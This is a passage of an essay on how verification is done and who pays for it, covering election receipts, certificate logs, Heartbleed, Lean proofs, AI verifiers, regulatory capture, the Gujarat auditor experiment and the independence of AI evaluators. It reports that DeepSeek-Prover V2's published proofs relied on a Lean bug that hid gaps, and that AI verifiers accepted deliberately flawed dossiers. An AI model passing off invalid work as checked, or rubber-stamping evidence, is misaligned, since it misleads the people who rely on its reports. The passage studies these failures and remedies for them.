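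One careful reader can protect everyone who uses a proof, but an election needs many careful voters. Bernhard and colleagues consider an election with a 1% margin and 1,000 voters at each polling place. The winner leads by ten votes at each, so a cheat has to switch five. If voters catch and correct 20% of the altered ballots, the cheat has to alter about six, and on average 1.25 voters complain. Officials would probably assume that those voters had pressed the wrong button. If voters catch 80%, the cheat has to alter 25 ballots and 20 people complain, which is much harder to ignore.

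Some online voting systems let voters confirm that the server received their vote. In Estonia, nearly 10% of internet voters did so in the 2024 European election, the highest rate to date according to *I-voting*, published by RIA, the state authority that runs the system. In an Australian state election, 40% of the voters surveyed said they were likely to look up their receipts, but people looked up only about 13% of receipts, according to *Secure and Verifiable Electronic Voting in Practice* (2015). Rates were much higher in two ballots described in *Towards end-to-end verifiable online voting* (2019), with 942 and 315 votes. The organisers invited voters to check after voting had closed, and the number of checks came to 53% and 47% of the votes.

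Even if only 10% of voters check their votes, they can expose large-scale fraud. If someone alters 50 votes at random and each voter has a 10% chance of checking, the probability that all 50 alterations go undetected is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. For five altered votes, it is 59%. These figures hold only if the cheat can't predict who will check. Malicious software on a voting machine might be able to. For example, if further research confirms that people who fill in every race are more careful, the software could avoid detection by leaving their votes unaltered.

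One competent person can check an election's vote total on everyone's behalf. In a 2022 pilot in Preston, Idaho, the organisers published an encrypted record of the election that anyone could test. ElectionGuard's *Preston Idaho 2022* reports that MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, wrote its own program to test it. MITRE could check the arithmetic for the whole town, but each voter still had to confirm that the record contained her own vote.

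### Public logs and open code

Anyone may also check website certificates. When a browser opens a secure site, the site presents a certificate in which a certificate authority vouches for its identity. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, issued false certificates for Google and other sites, and someone used them to spy on people in Iran. Engineers at Google responded by designing Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that record new certificates. Chrome requires certificates issued since 2018 to appear in such logs, so site owners can search the logs for certificates they didn't request.

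Few website owners can monitor the certificate logs alone. Bingyu Li and colleagues, in *Certificate Transparency in the Wild* (2019), found that even the smallest set of logs a monitor had to follow grew by about 5 million records, or 28 gigabytes, every day. Owners therefore rely on a handful of services that read the logs for them. The researchers tested five of these services on 6,000 websites. None could guarantee a complete list of a site's certificates, and for some sites all five together probably missed some.

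Even a company well equipped to check public logs can miss what is in them. Cloudflare runs certificate logs and sells monitoring to customers. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian authority called Fina issued twelve certificates for Cloudflare's address 1.1.1.1 without permission. The certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, after someone reported them on a mailing list. Cloudflare said its alerts had not covered certificates for IP addresses and had not been filtered well enough to be useful. It found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

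Programmers who publish their code often hope that readers will find the mistakes. In Eric Raymond's words, "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." The best-known counterexample is Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL, the free software that many websites use for encryption. OpenSSL had a feature that let one computer send another a short piece of text, along with its length, and get the same text back. The code did not compare the stated length with the real one, so an attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive whatever lay next to that byte in the server's memory, which might include passwords or secret keys.

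The Heartbleed bug was in an OpenSSL feature that one programmer wrote and another reviewed. OpenSSL released the feature in March 2012, and nobody reported the bug until April 2014, when about half a million secure web servers were vulnerable. Anyone could have read the code in those two years, and many rich companies depended on it. But the project had only one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Together, the users had a great deal to lose, yet each could assume that somebody else had read the code. When researchers at Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon examined it closely, they found the bug independently.

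Technology companies then pledged several million dollars for OpenSSL and similar projects, which in effect meant paying people to check the code instead of relying on the public to do it. AI has since made this checking cheaper. In January 2026 the OpenSSL project announced twelve vulnerabilities, some of which had been in the code for more than twenty years, and the security company AISLE said its AI system had found all of them.

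### More proofs than reviewers

Errors in Lean proofs are less likely than Heartbleed to go unnoticed, because computers can recheck the proofs automatically, as the Lean Kernel Arena does. But people may forget even a very easy check when it isn't automatic. In April 2025 a user named Wang Jingting noticed that some published proofs by the AI system DeepSeek-Prover V2 were invalid. The proofs relied on a bug that stopped Lean from warning about a gap in a proof. A single command, `#print axioms`, would have revealed the gap.

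Niels Voss recalled that episode in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a forum discussion started by Rute (2025). Rute worried that amateurs, professional mathematicians and AI companies were all starting to offer Lean proofs while the Lean community had no clear guidance on what counted as a proof. Many proofs by cranks or AI systems didn't even compile. Elliot Glazer suggested a website where anyone could paste in a proof of a famous conjecture and see either congratulations or the first thing wrong with it.

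Such a site would require almost no work from volunteers per submission, provided that specialists first agreed on the formal statement. Timothy Chow pointed out that this is realistic for well-known problems but much harder for an ordinary theorem in a preprint, because an average referee can't easily tell whether the Lean version matches the one in the paper. Glazer thought the best advice for such a referee was still to "consult a Lean expert".

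There are not enough experts to check every result. Roughly 400 of the main results in OpenAI's October release had no Lean version. At a week each, one referee would need more than eight working years to check them.

AI has also made it easier to submit work without making it equally easier to review. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the free software project curl, stopped paying for reports of security flaws at the end of January 2026, after AI-written reports had overwhelmed its small team. Many described flaws that did not exist, and each could take a volunteer hours to dismiss. TrueBit was designed to discourage false alarms by requiring challengers to put down a deposit and charging them if their challenge fails. When mathematicians ask for a Lean proof before reading a paper, as Buzzard did, the effect is similar because the author has to do the work first.

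### AI agents as checkers

AI agents could take on much of this reviewing. They don't get bored, and a sceptical reader can run one without waiting for a volunteer. But it is much safer to have an agent run a kernel and report the result than to have it read a lot of evidence and give its own opinion.

In *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026) tested the second kind of agent on computer networks. In their system, AI agents change the settings of routers, the devices that direct traffic. Ordinary software then collects observations from the routers into a dossier, and an AI verifier judges whether the dossier shows that the change worked.

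The researchers made four altered copies of each of six sound dossiers. The first contained an outdated snapshot, and the second, output from a command not on the approved list. In the third, a later observation contradicted an earlier one. The fourth presented a summary from monitoring software as if it were raw router output. All 24 altered dossiers had the correct format and passed the system's existing automatic tests.

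Two verifiers, based on GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, judged every dossier three times. Both accepted all six sound dossiers and all 24 altered ones every time. A simple rule-based program accepted the six sound dossiers and rejected all 24 altered ones.

The program's perfect score is weak evidence of how it would do elsewhere, because the researchers had written its rules for these four defects. It would probably miss a fifth. The verifiers' failure is more informative, though both ran on small models and stronger ones might have done better. Someone who saw six favourable verdicts from two models on a dossier could easily have taken them for six independent checks. Zhang and colleagues recommend fixed rules for any defect that people can define precisely, and found no evidence that the AI verifier added anything to their existing rules.

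Agents may be more useful for writing such rules than for replacing them. An agent could read a thousand old dossiers, suggest what might go wrong and turn each suggestion into a test that runs on every new dossier with almost no effort. People would still have to decide which tests matter, but only once for each type of defect rather than for each dossier.

Anyone who relies on an AI verifier can borrow TrueBit's idea and occasionally submit a dossier with a known defect. If the verifier accepts it, the verifier's other verdicts deserve less trust. This costs far less than TrueBit's jackpots, because a model checks without a reward. The test measures only whether the verifier catches the kinds of defect that somebody thought to plant.

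## Capture and accountability when few can check

Capture occurs when a checker's verdicts shift toward the interests of the party being examined. If only three teams may examine a company's records, the company needs to influence only those three, whereas it could not silence everyone who could use Lean to check a false proof it published. Capture does not require a bribe. A checker who hopes for another contract, or who has gradually adopted the company's point of view, may soften a verdict without deciding to lie.

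### Why industries win over their regulators

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. One example was the quotas on imported oil, which cost Americans at least $5 billion a year. That came to about $25 a person, too little for most people to campaign about or even notice. The same quotas were worth about $2.5 billion to a single industry, which had a strong reason to lobby for them.

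Stigler looked for the same pattern in the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks competed with railways mainly over short distances, so he expected railways to oppose heavy trucks most strongly where their own average haul was short. Limits were stricter in those states, and looser where farmers owned many trucks. They were also looser where the roads were better, so states may also have been trying to protect their roads. Fifty years after Stigler wrote, an essay in ProMarket criticised him for overclaiming by calling capture the rule.

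*The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, by Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole (1991), models a Congress that depends on an agency for information about a firm. The agency can hide what it learns. Laffont and Tirole found that an interest group has more power when it gains from inefficient regulation. They measure inefficiency by how much more the industry knows than Congress. One remedy is to reduce what the industry gains from the agency's silence. If a regulator repays a firm's costs, for instance, the firm gains little by hiding that its costs could be lower, though it also has less reason to cut them. A public Lean proof leaves a referee much less to hide, because everyone has the same files.

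### Who pays for the verdict

Economists call a service a credence good if the buyer may be unable to judge its quality even after using it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term. A driver can tell that her car runs again, but not whether it needed a new gearbox. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) surveys how experts can exploit this, for example by charging for work they never did or selling treatment the buyer didn't need.

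A safety verdict on an AI model, like a mechanic's diagnosis, is a credence good, meaning that its quality is hard to judge even afterwards. If an evaluator calls a model low-risk and nothing goes wrong for a year, the public still can't tell whether the evaluator tested it carefully. A driver at least wants an honest diagnosis, but a company that pays for its own evaluation may prefer a favourable verdict, and it can easily see whether it got one.

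Credit ratings raise the same problem. A rating agency estimates how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Agencies used to sell their ratings to investors, but Moody's began charging borrowers in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (2012), John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while only Moody's charged borrowers. After S&P switched, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds with a stronger conflict of interest, such as those likely to bring in larger fees.

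Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, mention two more studies of ratings. Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared an agency that charges borrowers with one that charges investors, and found that their ratings of the same company differed more when the agency that charges borrowers had more business at stake. John Griffin and Dragon Tang found that, within a single agency, the team that monitored complex securities judged them more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side, so a lack of expertise does not explain the agency's bad ratings.

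Analysts' career interests may also affect their ratings. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia studied analysts who left to work for companies they had rated. Before leaving, these analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers, but not those of other companies.

A shared outlook is harder to measure. In 1997, Max Bazerman, Kimberly Morgan and George Loewenstein argued that auditors who become deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to remain impartial. If they were right, even auditors who meant to be honest would favor their clients, and better incentives might not help much.

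### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues tested better incentives for auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit. Under the usual system, the factory hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for a false report. Even so, factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

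The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and ran for two years. The researchers chose about half of the plants at random for a reformed system with four parts:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, about $900, whatever the report contained.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
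- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the rechecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Toward the end, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants under the usual system, without telling the auditors in advance. Auditors had reported that 93% of those plants were within the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the colleges found that 59% were over it. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

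| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Rechecks in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| False reports that a pollutant was within its limit | 29% of readings | About 5% |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | About 0.09 |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more violations at plants under the reformed system, so the reform did not work only by attracting better auditors. This is good evidence against the more pessimistic view of auditors' psychology, at least for measurements that others can repeat.

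About six months after the last audits, emissions at plants under the reformed system were on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the usual system, mostly because of cleaner waste water. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the researchers' network, J-PAL, gives the reduction as 28%. The dirtiest plants accounted for the reduction, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties mostly for extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off power in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% where the excess was less than half the limit. The size of the reduction is less certain than the effect on the reports, because a few very dirty plants raised the average under the usual system. Capping the highest 1% of readings lowers the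 estimate to 0.11 standard deviations.

The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The parts also depend on one another. If nobody rechecked their work, auditors could take a higher fee without reporting more accurately, and rechecks would help less if factories could still hire auditors known for leniency.

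In 2015, Gujarat adopted a fixed fee for auditors across the state and began using software to assign them at random. 3ie, a non-profit that supported the experiment, reports that academic auditors now recheck the work, but its account doesn't include results since the change. Duflo and colleagues warned that the effect of these reforms could fade, for example if the recheckers began to collude with the auditors.

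### How many checkers are enough

More checkers make it harder to suppress an error. Suppose that *n* people have found a company's claim to be false, and that one honest refutation would expose it. If each person stays silent with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that all of them stay silent is *q*^*n*. With *q* = 0.5, this is 12.5% for three checkers and about one in a million for twenty.

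Now suppose there is also a probability *r* that something silences all of them together. They might have the same funder, or use a software tool with the same bug. The chance of silence becomes

*r* + (1 − *r*)*q*^*n*,

which never falls below *r*.

| Checkers | No common cause | *r* = 1% | *r* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50.5% | 52.5% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 13.4% | 16.9% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.1% |
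| 20 | 0.0001% | 1.0% | 5.0% |

If *r* is 5%, going from three checkers to ten helps a lot, but going from ten to a thousand adds almost nothing. Finding a second funder or using a different tool would help more. A company that wants to suppress an error would have to pay twenty times as much to bribe twenty independent checkers as to bribe one, but if they share a funder, influencing that funder might cost no more than a single bribe.

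The model also assumes that outsiders can recognise a refutation. They can if it is a counterexample or an invalid step in a public proof, but an evaluator who finds a problem in confidential logs may be able to say only that she disagrees with her colleagues. If outsiders side with the majority and *q* = 0.5, the majority will be silent half of the time for any odd number of checkers. Adding checkers then helps only if each is more likely than not to speak up. A small group that can publish its evidence may therefore protect people better than a large group that cannot.

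### Evaluators who need a company's permission

AI evaluators depend on AI companies mainly for access. Even Transluce, which takes no fee from OpenAI, can't do its work without the company's permission. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may wonder whether the company will invite it back for the next model.

Payment can cause problems as well, as it did when OpenAI funded Epoch's FrontierMath test. Career ties are also common in such a small field. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, and evaluators need people with that kind of experience. METR now works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, so a blind spot in its methods could affect its verdicts on two leading companies, much as a bug in shared software can affect several proof checkers.

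These pressures are not evidence that any evaluator has softened a verdict, but a reader who has only the reports would find it hard to tell whether one had. The reports from Gujarat's auditors also looked plausible until someone remeasured the same chimneys.

Companies have real reasons to limit access. Each additional person with access to a model's weights gives thieves another person they might steal them from. Logs can contain customers' private conversations, and a report that describes an unrepaired weakness could help attackers. Anthropic has also argued that some details of its research would help competitors move faster, which could make AI development more dangerous. Companies also can't easily let everyone test their models for dangerous answers, because a researcher who asks how to make a weapon is hard to distinguish from someone who wants to make one.

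Shayne Longpre and colleagues, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), found that companies' rules against misuse also discourage honest researchers, who fear losing their accounts or facing legal action. They asked companies to promise not to punish good-faith safety research. They considered the companies' own access programmes a poor substitute, partly because these are not independent of corporate interests.

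Most of the companies' reasons concern what an evaluator may see or publish. They are much weaker reasons for letting a company choose its evaluator or decide alone which passages to remove. An official with security clearance and no stake in the company could settle disputes over what to withhold, as judges already do when businesses ask a court to keep documents secret.

### Who answers for a wrong verdict

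A check that anyone can run may leave nobody responsible for the result. If Lean's kernel wrongly accepts a proof, the user has no claim against its developers, because Lean, like most free software, is licensed without a warranty. The developers explained and repaired the Collatz bug promptly, but they had no legal duty to do so. By contrast, a surgeon's patients can sue her, and a medical board can strike her off.

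Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, point out that societies let surgeons operate without any theory of how surgeons think, relying instead on examinations, monitoring, lawsuits and the power to withdraw permission. They propose similar treatment for AI in sensitive areas such as health care and criminal justice. Each use would need its own authorisation, with a named party responsible for it and a way for affected people to appeal. Excellent test results could not make up for the lack of a responsible party.

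Liability can improve an expert's work even when the customer can't judge it. In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Uwe Dulleck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter report an experiment in which 936 people traded as customers and expert sellers. The market worked much better when sellers had to provide a treatment that solved the customer's problem. Letting customers see which treatment they had received helped little, although in theory it should also have worked.

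A penalty deters only people who expect to be caught. Gujarat's auditors risked losing their certificates but filed false reports anyway, because hardly anyone repeated their measurements. Penalties can also arrive late. American rating agencies long argued in court that their ratings were opinions protected by the Constitution. S&P did not settle claims that it had inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis until 2015, when it paid $1.375 billion.

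When an expert relies on AI, the law also has to decide whether she or the developer should pay for mistakes. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) analyses this choice with a mathematical model. For example, a doctor can give a patient a safe treatment or a risky one. An AI system advises her on whether the risky one is suitable, and she can check the advice before following it. The advice is correct when the system is reliable and no better than a coin toss when it hallucinates.

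The researchers illustrate the model with numbers that make the incentives easy to follow. Giving the risky treatment is worth 4 to the doctor, but it would harm 30% of patients. Each injury costs the patient 20 and damages the doctor's reputation by 4. A check costs 0.2 and detects 80% of hallucinations. Suppose also that the system is reliable 60% of the time and advises on 1,000 patients:

| | Doctor follows favourable advice | Doctor checks favourable advice first |
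|---|---|---|
| Successful risky treatments | 560 | 448 |
| Injuries | 60 | 12 |
| Total cost of checks | 0 | 124 |

Checking costs the doctor 124 directly, and she loses another 448 from 112 successful treatments because she discards some advice that was right by luck. If she has to compensate patients, each injury costs her 24, less the 4 she earned from the treatment. Checking prevents 48 injuries, which saves her 960. That exceeds the 572 she loses by checking, so she checks. If the developer pays the compensation, she loses only 4 in reputation from each injury, which the 4 she earned from the treatment offsets. She then gains nothing by preventing injuries, so she never checks.

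With these numbers, a liable doctor checks the system's advice when its reliability is between about 14% and 89%. Below that range she ignores the advice, and above it she follows the advice without checking.

Making the developer liable also gives it a reason to invest in accuracy. Doctors can't see how much it has invested, so it can't charge them more for investing, and without liability it would have no reason to invest at all. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the expert should be liable only if that leads her to check the output, and that the developer should be liable once systems are reliable enough. But good checking can also weaken the developer's incentive. If users catch 80% of hallucinations, a liable developer gains only a fifth as much from preventing them as it would if users caught none.

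One compromise would make the developer pay only if the expert had checked. Courts would then need a way to tell whether she had, and experts might check mainly to protect themselves. But the conflict between the two kinds of liability disappears if everybody can observe the system's accuracy. The developer can then charge more for a better system, and making the expert liable gives both of them the right incentives. Public tests with sound answer keys could therefore make experts more accountable, even when no outsider can check an individual diagnosis.

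The model assumes that whoever is liable can afford to pay. A small non-profit evaluator could never pay for a catastrophe, and might protect itself by refusing to give clear verdicts. Fear of lawsuits could also bias it towards favourable reports if only companies seem likely to sue. A company can easily identify the report that hurt its business, while people injured after a favourable report would struggle to prove that the evaluator's mistake was the cause.

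### Licences, random assignment and shared funds

Governments could license AI evaluators as they license doctors. A licence gives the public some evidence of competence, and a regulator can revoke it. But licensing also reduces the number of checkers. Stigler saw occupational licences mainly as a way for a profession to keep out competitors. In his figures for 1960, members of licensed professions earned an average of $8,741 a year and members of unlicensed ones $5,768, though the licensed group also tended to have more schooling.

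If large AI companies helped write the licensing requirements for evaluators, they could favour evaluators they already knew. Olšák, who exposed flaws in a formal version of the Navier–Stokes problem while admitting that he knew little about fluids, might never have qualified. A licence would make more sense for handling weights or private records than for criticising what a company has published.

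Random assignment would take the choice of evaluator away from the company. In 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign rating agencies to certain complex securities, but Congress replaced the plan with a study, and regulators never introduced the assignment system. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. This fits Stigler's theory of regulation, since the companies that choose their own auditors have the most to lose from such a reform.

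AI also has a shortage of evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, but only a handful of organisations can examine a leading AI company's internal models. If four are qualified and two have conflicts of interest, a lottery can only choose between the other two. Evaluators need time to learn how a company works. For complex audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning each auditor for more than a year. A company should be able to object to an evaluator on specific security grounds, but somebody else should rule on the objection.

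With pooled funding, companies would pay into a common fund by a fixed formula, and the fund would pay the evaluators, so an evaluator's income wouldn't depend on pleasing any one company. However, whoever controlled a single fund could put pressure on all the evaluators, and adding more of them wouldn't help. Several funds with separate boards would be safer. Evaluators would also need a legal right of access that a company couldn't withdraw after a bad report, since funding alone wouldn't give them access.

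None of these measures would reveal a careless evaluator, so rechecks are worth adding to any of them. A second team could repeat a random fifth of the tests on the same version of the model, without the first team knowing which ones. The company would have to preserve that version and its logs, and give both teams the same access. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the whole reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. Rechecking an AI evaluation would cost far more, and some of the evidence, such as an evaluator's impressions from talking to staff, would be hard to recheck.
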